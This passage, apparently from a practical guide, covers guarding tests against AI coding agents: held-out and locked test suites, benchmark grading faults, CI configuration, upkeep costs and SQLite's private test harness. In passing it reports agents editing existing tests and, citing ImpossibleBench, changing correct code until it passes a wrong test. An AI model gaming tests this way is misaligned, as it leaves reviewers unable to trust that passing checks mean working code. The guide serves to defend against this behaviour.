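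The study also tested letting the agent see the test used to judge its fix. On the 62 Go bugs, showing Sonnet 4.0 the code that triggers the crash raised the number of crashes it stopped from 43 to 59. The number of fixes that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The study ran each condition once, so the smaller increase could be due to chance.

An agent correctly fixed a bug in Fiber, a web framework written in Go, but the benchmark recorded a failure because the agent had also expanded an existing test to cover the fix. The maintainers had changed the same test, so the grading script could not apply their edits on top of the agent's and stopped before running the maintainers' test. Such collisions affected about 32% of the cases in one full run. The researchers' script now restores the original test files before adding the maintainers' changes.

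Dan and colleagues found the same fault in SWE-bench Pro, where it caused 44 runs to fail. The shop's acceptance job avoids it by keeping the held-out tests in a separate folder. The helper file that those tests import should be in that folder too, because an agent's edit to a shared copy could make a correct function fail the tests.

### Where a team's own tests differ

The false rejections in these benchmarks occur largely because the developers wrote the tests around a solution they already had, for an issue they had often discussed at length elsewhere. A team that writes its tests from the specification before any code exists has no solution to copy names and details from.

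But the team doesn't have the benchmark's main safeguard, a known good solution. Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong patches. Of the 105 that gave clear results when run on the real fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. The mistakes in the tests included a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Without the real fix, each of those tests might have looked like evidence against the agent's code.

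A known good solution doesn't catch everything either. The pylint test passes on the fix it came with and still rejects other correct solutions.

For a team that investigates failures, the evidence on false acceptances is more worrying than the evidence on false rejections. A benchmark grades once and nobody asks the issue's author what they meant, so when it wrongly fails a solution, the score ends up too low. In the shop, if the refund owner learns that a test demands something the description left out, they can correct the test or the description and run the job again. That takes some time, but a wrongly accepted change may reach customers without anyone looking at it again.

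Held-out tests that nobody reviews can make the software worse. If failures go straight back to the agent with no person in between, the agent may change correct code until it passes a wrong test, as many agents did in ImpossibleBench.

Benchmarks also have many attempts at each task, which helps to find faulty tests. Dan and colleagues had a model examine the failures of four agent set-ups on every task, which flagged 39 tasks that comparing the written instructions with the tests had missed. A team with a single attempt can't compare failures this way, but for an important change it could run two or three agents separately. If they all fail the same test in the same way, the description is probably unclear, although the agents may share a misunderstanding.

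### Checks for a reviewer's own held-out tests

Having someone else build the code from the description can show whether the description is complete. In SWE-bench Pro V2, engineers kept a change to a task's instructions only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the real fix, could follow the new instructions and pass the hidden tests. In the shop, a colleague who hasn't seen the six refund tests would write the function from the five clauses. The test author's own rough version can't replace the colleague's, because the author knows what the tests expect and may fill in missing details without noticing.

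The author should run the tests on code that lacks the new behaviour. Dan and colleagues confirmed that an empty patch fails every task. The shop's existing function would fail all six tests for the wrong reason, because it doesn't accept the new parameters, so the author should use a version that accepts but ignores them. Four tests should then fail. The tests of a refund of exactly 500 and of a duplicate refund should pass, because the old behaviour already satisfies them.

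A model's prediction that a test would catch a mistake needs to be checked by running the test. Rajan checked 61 such predictions this way, and only 31 were right.

Each test should be run more than once, because a test that passes only on some runs of a correct function will eventually reject good work. Le and colleagues ran every crashing input ten times, since some bugs don't appear every time. The list of tests that decide the result should also name each test individually. Dan and colleagues removed 16 tasks whose list named a whole file, because any unrelated failure in the file would fail a correct change.

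**Separate a failed test from a test that didn't run.** Help Net Security, in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises buyers of AI security tools to ask how the vendor counted timeouts and pipeline errors. The shop's acceptance job currently reports all of these as failures. This version of its test step tells them apart:

```yaml
      - name: Run the tests without a network
        id: tests
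        run: |
          code=0
          docker run --rm --network none \
            -e PYTEST_DISABLE_PLUGIN_AUTOLOAD=1 \
            -v "$PWD/heldout/tests":/heldout:ro candidate \
            python -m pytest -p no:cacheprovider /heldout || code=$?
          case $code in
            0) state=success ;;
            1) state=failure ;;
            *) state=error ;;
          esac
          echo "state=$state" >> "$GITHUB_OUTPUT"
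```

In the step that returns the result, `STATE` becomes `${{ steps.tests.outputs.state || 'error' }}`. Pytest exits with code 1 when tests ran and at least one failed, and with other codes when, for example, it can't import a test file. GitHub blocks the merge for both `failure` and `error`, but the owner knows from an `error` to check the job before blaming the agent. A wrong parameter name still appears as an ordinary failure, so the owner has to read the log for failures too.

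The tests written in advance are still the fairest measure, but Yao and colleagues' results suggest that they miss many mistakes specific to one program. The reviewer can therefore add a few tests after reading the finished code, each for a clause that the code may violate. As with the other held-out tests, a clause must require the expected result, and the colleague's version of the function must pass each test.

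**The shop should correct a failing test only if the requirement calls for it.** Dan and colleagues never edited a test to match its instructions, because weakening a test would change what the benchmark measures. The shop doesn't need to keep scores comparable, so it can correct a test that is too strict.

Code that passes every test still needs review. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that had passed their tests. The shop's refund function could pass all six tests and still be hard to maintain, or break a feature that the tests don't cover.

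## Updating protected and held-out tests, and what the upkeep costs

When a requirement changes and its test is locked or held out, someone with authority over the test has to decide what it should now check and edit it. The amount of work depends mainly on how often tests need to change.

### How often existing tests change

Milanese and colleagues found that, within the same repository and for changes of the same size, the odds of adding a test were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high when an agent took part. Agents modified and deleted existing tests less often than people did, but still modified them often. The table gives the estimated share of pull requests in a typical repository that added, modified or deleted a test at least once, first for people's pull requests and then for agent-supported ones. It covers only pull requests that changed test code.

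| Tests concerned | Added | Modified | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that call production code changed in the same pull request | 34.5% / 43.3% | 26.4% / 21.7% | 4.6% / 3.7% |
| Other tests, in pull requests that also change production code | 47.3% / 57.7% | 52.8% / 44.9% | 7.2% / 4.6% |
| Tests in pull requests that change only tests | 40.3% / 46.9% | 72.6% / 66.1% | 8.1% / 4.6% |

About 55% of agent-supported pull requests in a typical repository change test code. Combined with the table, this means that roughly 26% to 37% of all agent-supported pull requests modify an existing test. The range is wide because one pull request can count in both of the first two rows. A team that locks every test can therefore expect the lock to interfere with about one agent pull request in three, unless the tests' owners update them beforehand.

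These are averages for merged Java pull requests, mostly from small, young projects. Agents modified tests more often than people did in 26% to 31% of the repositories. The study also can't separate what agents tend to do from the tasks developers give them. Adding a test is a self-contained job, but changing one requires working out what it was meant to check.

People have neglected old tests too. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs by Pinto, Sinha and Orso, in which most test changes were additions. Developers deleted tests that failed after a change more often than they repaired them, usually because the code being tested no longer existed. Levin and Yehudai's 2017 study of 61 Java projects found that in half of them, fewer than a quarter of bug-fixing commits touched any test.

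Agents and people differed least in deleting tests that call the changed code. Agents may delete tests mainly when a change forces them to, and rarely because a test is obsolete. If so, test suites will grow and people will take on more of the upkeep, although Milanese and colleagues say that only a study of projects over time could show this.

One suggestion is to ask agents explicitly to review the tests linked to the code they change. This works with locked tests because the agent only needs to read them. It can list each test that exercises the changed code, including those that still pass, and say whether the new requirement makes it out of date.

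### Three ways to change a locked test

Since CI restores the owner's tests, a pull request with both the new refund rule and the matching test edits still fails two of the old tests. The test change therefore has to reach the base branch before the code.

**The owner changes the test first.** This suits a requirement that the team has decided to change.

1. The owner edits the tests on a separate protected branch, here `refund-tests`, and opens a pull request from it to `main`. Another owner approves it.
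2. The agent's pull request targets `refund-tests`, so CI judges the new code with the updated tests.
3. When the code passes and a reviewer accepts it, the owner merges the test change into `main` and deletes `refund-tests`. GitHub then points the agent's pull request at `main`.
4. The agent updates its branch from `main`, which starts the checks again, and someone merges the code.

Two tests on `main` fail between the merges and block other people's pull requests, so the second merge should follow the first within minutes. The check on the owner's pull request runs the old tests on the old code, so it passes whether or not the edited tests work. The evidence that they work comes from the agent's pull request.

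**The agent proposes the edit.** This suits changes whose effect on the tests is hard to predict. The agent puts its test edits in a pull request of their own and gives a reason for each:

```
Test:                  test_large_refund
Edit:                  passes an Approval for the refund of 600
Required by:           clause 1
Old test on new code:  fails with ApprovalRequired
New test on old code:  fails, unknown parameter "approval"
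```

The owner checks the cited clause, removes any edit that no clause requires, and merges in the same order as before. Edits to tests that the team flags instead of locking can stay in the same pull request as the code.

An agent should stop and report a test when it thinks the test is wrong but the task description doesn't settle the matter. The report should name the test, the result it expects and the clause of the description it seems to contradict. The owner then decides whether the code, the test or the description needs to change.

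### The refund change from start to finish

The agent's first pull request edited three tests, and the cross-run showed that only two of the edits followed from the approval rule. The owner makes those two on `refund-tests`. One of them looks like this:

```diff
 def test_large_refund():
     order = paid_order(total=800)
-    refund(order, amount=600)
+    granted = Approval(manager="mia", granted=True)
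+    refund(order, amount=600, requested_by="sam", approval=granted)
     assert order.balance == 200
```

The call changes because the rule requires an approval, but the expected balance stays the same. The test for a refund of 900 gets the same edit.

The third test, `test_duplicate_refund_refused`, was right all along. The agent discards its own edits to the tests and takes the owner's versions:

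```bash
git fetch origin
git restore --source=origin/refund-tests --staged --worktree -- tests
```

The duplicate test now fails, and the agent has to change the function so that it again refuses a repeated request. When all 40 tests pass, the manifest differs from the old one in two hashes. The owner then runs the six held-out tests before merging anything.

### When the rule behind a held-out test changes

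Suppose that a year later the shop raises the limit from 500 to 750. Searching the held-out tests for "clause 1", which sets the limit, finds only two of the six. The others cite different clauses but depend on the limit too. Running the old tests on a correct new version of the function gives this:

| Held-out test | Result under the new limit | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 | Passes, but 500 is no longer the edge | Test 750 |
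| 500.01 | Fails | Test 750.01 |
| Two refunds of 300 | Fails, since 600 needs no approval | Use two refunds of 400 |
| Self-approval of 700 | Fails | Refund 800 |
| Refused approval of 700 | Fails | Refund 800 |
| Approved duplicate of 700 | Passes, but 700 needs no approval | Refund 800 |

The owner will notice a failing test but can easily miss the two that pass. Those two would pass even if the function handled the new edge wrongly or skipped the duplicate check for approved refunds. So when a clause changes, the owner has to read every test in the group.

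If the held-out file defined the limit once at the top and calculated the amounts from it, this would be a one-line edit. The value must not come from the shop's code, because the tests would then accept any mistake the agent made in setting it.

### Refactors, snapshots and urgent fixes

A refactor changes how the code is organised but not what it does, and the old tests are the best evidence that it worked. Suppose that an agent renames `refund` to `issue_refund`. All 40 tests call the old name, so they would all fail. The team can avoid changing the code and the tests at the same time:

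1. The agent adds `issue_refund` and keeps `refund` as a one-line function that calls it. The old tests pass unchanged.
2. The owner renames the calls in the tests, with no change to the code.
3. The agent removes the old name.

If the agent proposes the edits in step 2, the owner can make the same replacement in the old file and compare the results:

```bash
git show main:tests/test_refunds.py \
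  | perl -pe 's/\brefund\b/issue_refund/g' \
  | diff - tests/test_refunds.py
```

If the command prints nothing, the agent changed only the name. Any line it prints needs a reader.

Bulk snapshot updates need similar treatment, because nobody can read 200 regenerated receipts attentively. Suppose that the only intended change is a new sentence about approvals. This command counts how often each changed line occurs, with the rarest first:

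```bash
git diff -U0 main -- tests/snapshots \
  | grep '^[-+][^-+]' | sort | uniq -c | sort -n
```

```
   1 +Tax: 0.00
   1 -Tax: 6.40
 200 +Refunds over 500 need a manager's approval.
```

The owner can check the common line once and then investigate the receipt that lost its tax. Before any of this, the team should regenerate the snapshots on `main` without a code change. If any differ, they contain a value that changes between runs, such as today's date, which will clutter every later update.

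Urgent fixes test the rules hardest, because people want the tests out of the way. At least two people should own each locked test, so that one is usually reachable. If nobody is, it is safer for a named on-call person to bypass the check for one merge than to let anyone weaken the test. The test stays as it was and keeps failing until the owner deals with it. If that blocks everyone else, the owner can add a skip that ends by itself:

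```python
@pytest.mark.skipif(date.today() < date(2026, 10, 16),
                    reason="Payment outage, owner reviews by 16 October")
```

Undoing a change follows the same order as making it. To roll back the approval rule, the owner reverts the test change first, then the code. A single pull request that reverted both would fail, because CI would run the new tests on the old code.

### What review and random failures cost

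Suppose a team gets 200 agent pull requests a week, 30% of them edit existing tests, and checking those edits takes 6 minutes per pull request. The 30% is close to the rate in the Java data, and the other figures are assumptions. The review takes 200 × 0.30 × 6 = 360 minutes, or 6 hours a week.

If 1 in 50 of those 60 pull requests contains a bad edit, a perfect reviewer finds about 1.2 a week and spends 5 hours of review per bad edit found. Five hours is little time to spend stopping an edit that would have let the shop pay refunds twice, but a lot for one that would have misaligned a column on an internal report.

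Reviewers may also have to check test changes more than once. Haque and colleagues found that later commits changed test files from the initial pull request in 4% of cases for Codex, 45% for Copilot and 59% for Devin. If new commits cancel earlier approvals, as recommended for locked tests, the owner has to approve again. Asking for the owner's approval after the code review has settled saves time.

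Held-out tests have a different running cost. Some tests occasionally fail on correct code because they depend on the time, on the order in which tests run, or on data left by an earlier test. If each of 50 tests fails at random 0.5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 22%

With six tests, the suite fails at random about 3% of the time. To keep a suite of 50 tests below 5%, each test can fail at random only about once in 1,000 runs. The owner can check this by running the whole suite repeatedly on a version known to be correct. After 59 clean runs in a row, the owner can be 95% confident that the suite fails at random less than 5% of the time.

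Random failures, like false rejections, make red runs less informative. If 16 changes are correct and the suite catches 4 wrong ones, random failures add about 3.6 red runs to the 4 real failures.

Running a failed test again and accepting a pass would cut the 22% to about 0.1%, but it would also make code that is wrong only some of the time more likely to pass. A function that pays twice on half of its attempts would pass the test 75% of the time instead of 50%. A better approach is to run the failed test many times on the known correct version. If it sometimes fails there, the test needs repair, and if it never does, the failure probably comes from the agent's code.

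This table totals a week of upkeep for such a team. Only the first two rows are based even partly on measured rates, so a team should use its own numbers.

| Work | Assumptions | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Checking edits to existing tests | 60 pull requests, 6 minutes each | 6.0 |
| Approving again after later commits | 45% of those, 3 minutes each | 1.4 |
| Updating locked tests | 10 changes of requirement, 20 minutes each | 3.3 |
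| Writing held-out tests | 3 features, 2 hours each | 6.0 |
| Investigating random failures | 20 runs on correct code, 22% red, 15 minutes each | 1.1 |
| Total | | 17.8 |

That is almost half of one person's working week. The tasks that take the most time are the ones where human judgement matters most, so automating them would remove much of the protection.

### How approval turns into habit

In the example above, an owner who approves every test edit without reading it is right 98% of the time. Day to day, that owner would be hard to distinguish from a careful one, and the temptation to approve edits unread grows as the queue gets longer.

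Agent-supported pull requests are becoming more common, including those that touch test files. Milanese and colleagues collected agent-supported pull requests over 16 months, and 40% of them were merged in the last two, March and April 2026. In Haque and colleagues' earlier data from popular projects, the number of Codex pull requests that touched test files rose from about 1,200 in May 2025 to about 5,300 in July.

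People seem to spend little time on many of these changes. In the Java repositories, the median agent-supported pull request was merged after 0.6 hours and the median human one after 9.7 hours, although the agent-supported ones were larger. Haque and colleagues found that half of the Codex pull requests with tests closed within about half a minute, with a median of 133 changed lines, and that projects merged 85% of them.

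Neither study measured whether anyone read the tests. A developer may have reviewed the work inside the agent tool before opening the pull request, and many of the Java projects have only a few contributors. Codex pull requests that included tests and were linked to a GitHub issue took a median of nearly 18 hours. Still, a required approval that takes half a minute has little value.

Owners can keep the queue short by reading only the high-risk edits, which the manifest and the cross-run help identify. A team can also check how carefully owners review by occasionally submitting a deliberately weakened test and recording whether the owner rejects it. If owners approve three of ten such edits, they probably miss a similar share of real edits that weaken tests, and the team should lock fewer tests or assign more reviewers. Whoever plants an edit must make sure it never reaches `main`.

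### A private suite that has lasted since 2008

The small team behind SQLite, a database engine that other programs embed, has maintained a demanding private test suite for many years. According to SQLite's *TH3*, the developers began building the test harness of that name in September 2008, partly because aircraft equipment makers were interested in the database. After ten months of intense work, the harness covered every branch of the core code and met a stricter aviation standard, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome. The developers have tested every release to this level since August 2009.

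TH3 now contains about 1.06 million lines of code, nearly seven times as many as SQLite itself, according to SQLite's developers. A full-coverage run executes about 2.4 million tests. To limit testing time, the developers usually run only a few minutes' worth of their public tests before each change to the code and save the longest runs for releases. For each release, people also work through a checklist of about 200 items by hand, because they sometimes notice a problem even when the test passes.

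Test upkeep takes a lot of developers' time. Willison (2026) quotes D. Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, who estimated in 2019 that the team probably spends half its time writing new tests. The developers don't count a bug as fixed until they have added a test that would reveal it. They describe keeping up full coverage as "laborious and time-consuming" and probably not worth the effort for a typical application.

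Hipp also says that PostgreSQL, another database engine, has few bugs without testing at this level, which he credits to elaborate peer review and a habit of leaving old, working code alone. SQLite's smaller team has no such review process, and he says its tests let it make major changes with confidence. An organisation that expects agents to rewrite a lot of code is closer to SQLite's position.

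SQLite's tests are easier to maintain for two reasons. TH3 uses only the published interface, so the developers can rewrite the internals without changing the tests. The requirements are also stable, with no breaking change to the file format since 2004, according to Hipp in 2023. Most business software doesn't have these advantages to the same degree, but a team can still write tests that use only the published interface.

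TH3 isn't a held-out suite in the sense used here. SQLite's developers first wrote it only for validation but now also use it for everyday development and debugging, so they know what it checks. It is private for business reasons, and Hipp explains in Changelog's *How SQLite is tested* that the team had hoped to sell it, but nobody bought it. SQLite said in May 2026 that it doesn't accept code from agents, so TH3 hasn't been used to check any for release. It does accept agents' bug reports if they include a test case that reproduces the problem, and its own developers write the fix.

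Even this much testing misses some mistakes. Willison reports that SQLite 3.54.0 returned the wrong kind of value from one way of building JSON, a common data format, and that version 3.54.1 corrected it to match the documentation. The correction broke the logging in Willison's software.

### Which code to flag, lock or cover with held-out tests

A team can't afford the same treatment for everything. The benefit of protection rises with the cost of a mistake, and the upkeep rises with how often the requirement changes. The shop's code might sort like this:

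| | The requirement rarely changes | The requirement changes often |
|---|---|---|
| **A mistake costs little** | Lock the tests, since the owner will seldom need to update them. Example: date formatting | Flag edits that could weaken a test, and let the agent make the rest. Example: receipt layout |
| **A mistake costs a lot** | Lock the tests and keep a held-out suite for years. Examples: refunds, payments, access rights | Lock the tests, keep the changing values in one file that the owner edits, and write a few held-out tests for each change. Example: tax rules |

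The longer a held-out test stays valid, the more code changes it can be used on for the same writing time. If the six refund tests take two hours to write and are used on 30 code changes before the rule is revised, that is 4 minutes per change. If the rule is revised after two changes, it is an hour per change, which can still be worthwhile for refunds but not for a receipt. Disclosing a test also shortens its useful life.

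The project's history shows which tests are stable. This command counts the commits that touched each test file in the past year:

```bash
git log --since="1 year ago" --format= --name-only -- tests \
  | grep . | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn
```

If a file near the top belongs to a part of the business that changes often, flagging is probably the better choice. But if the business rule has stayed the same, the tests are probably tied to the code's internals. The owner should rewrite them to use the published interface before locking them, because otherwise every refactor will need an approval.
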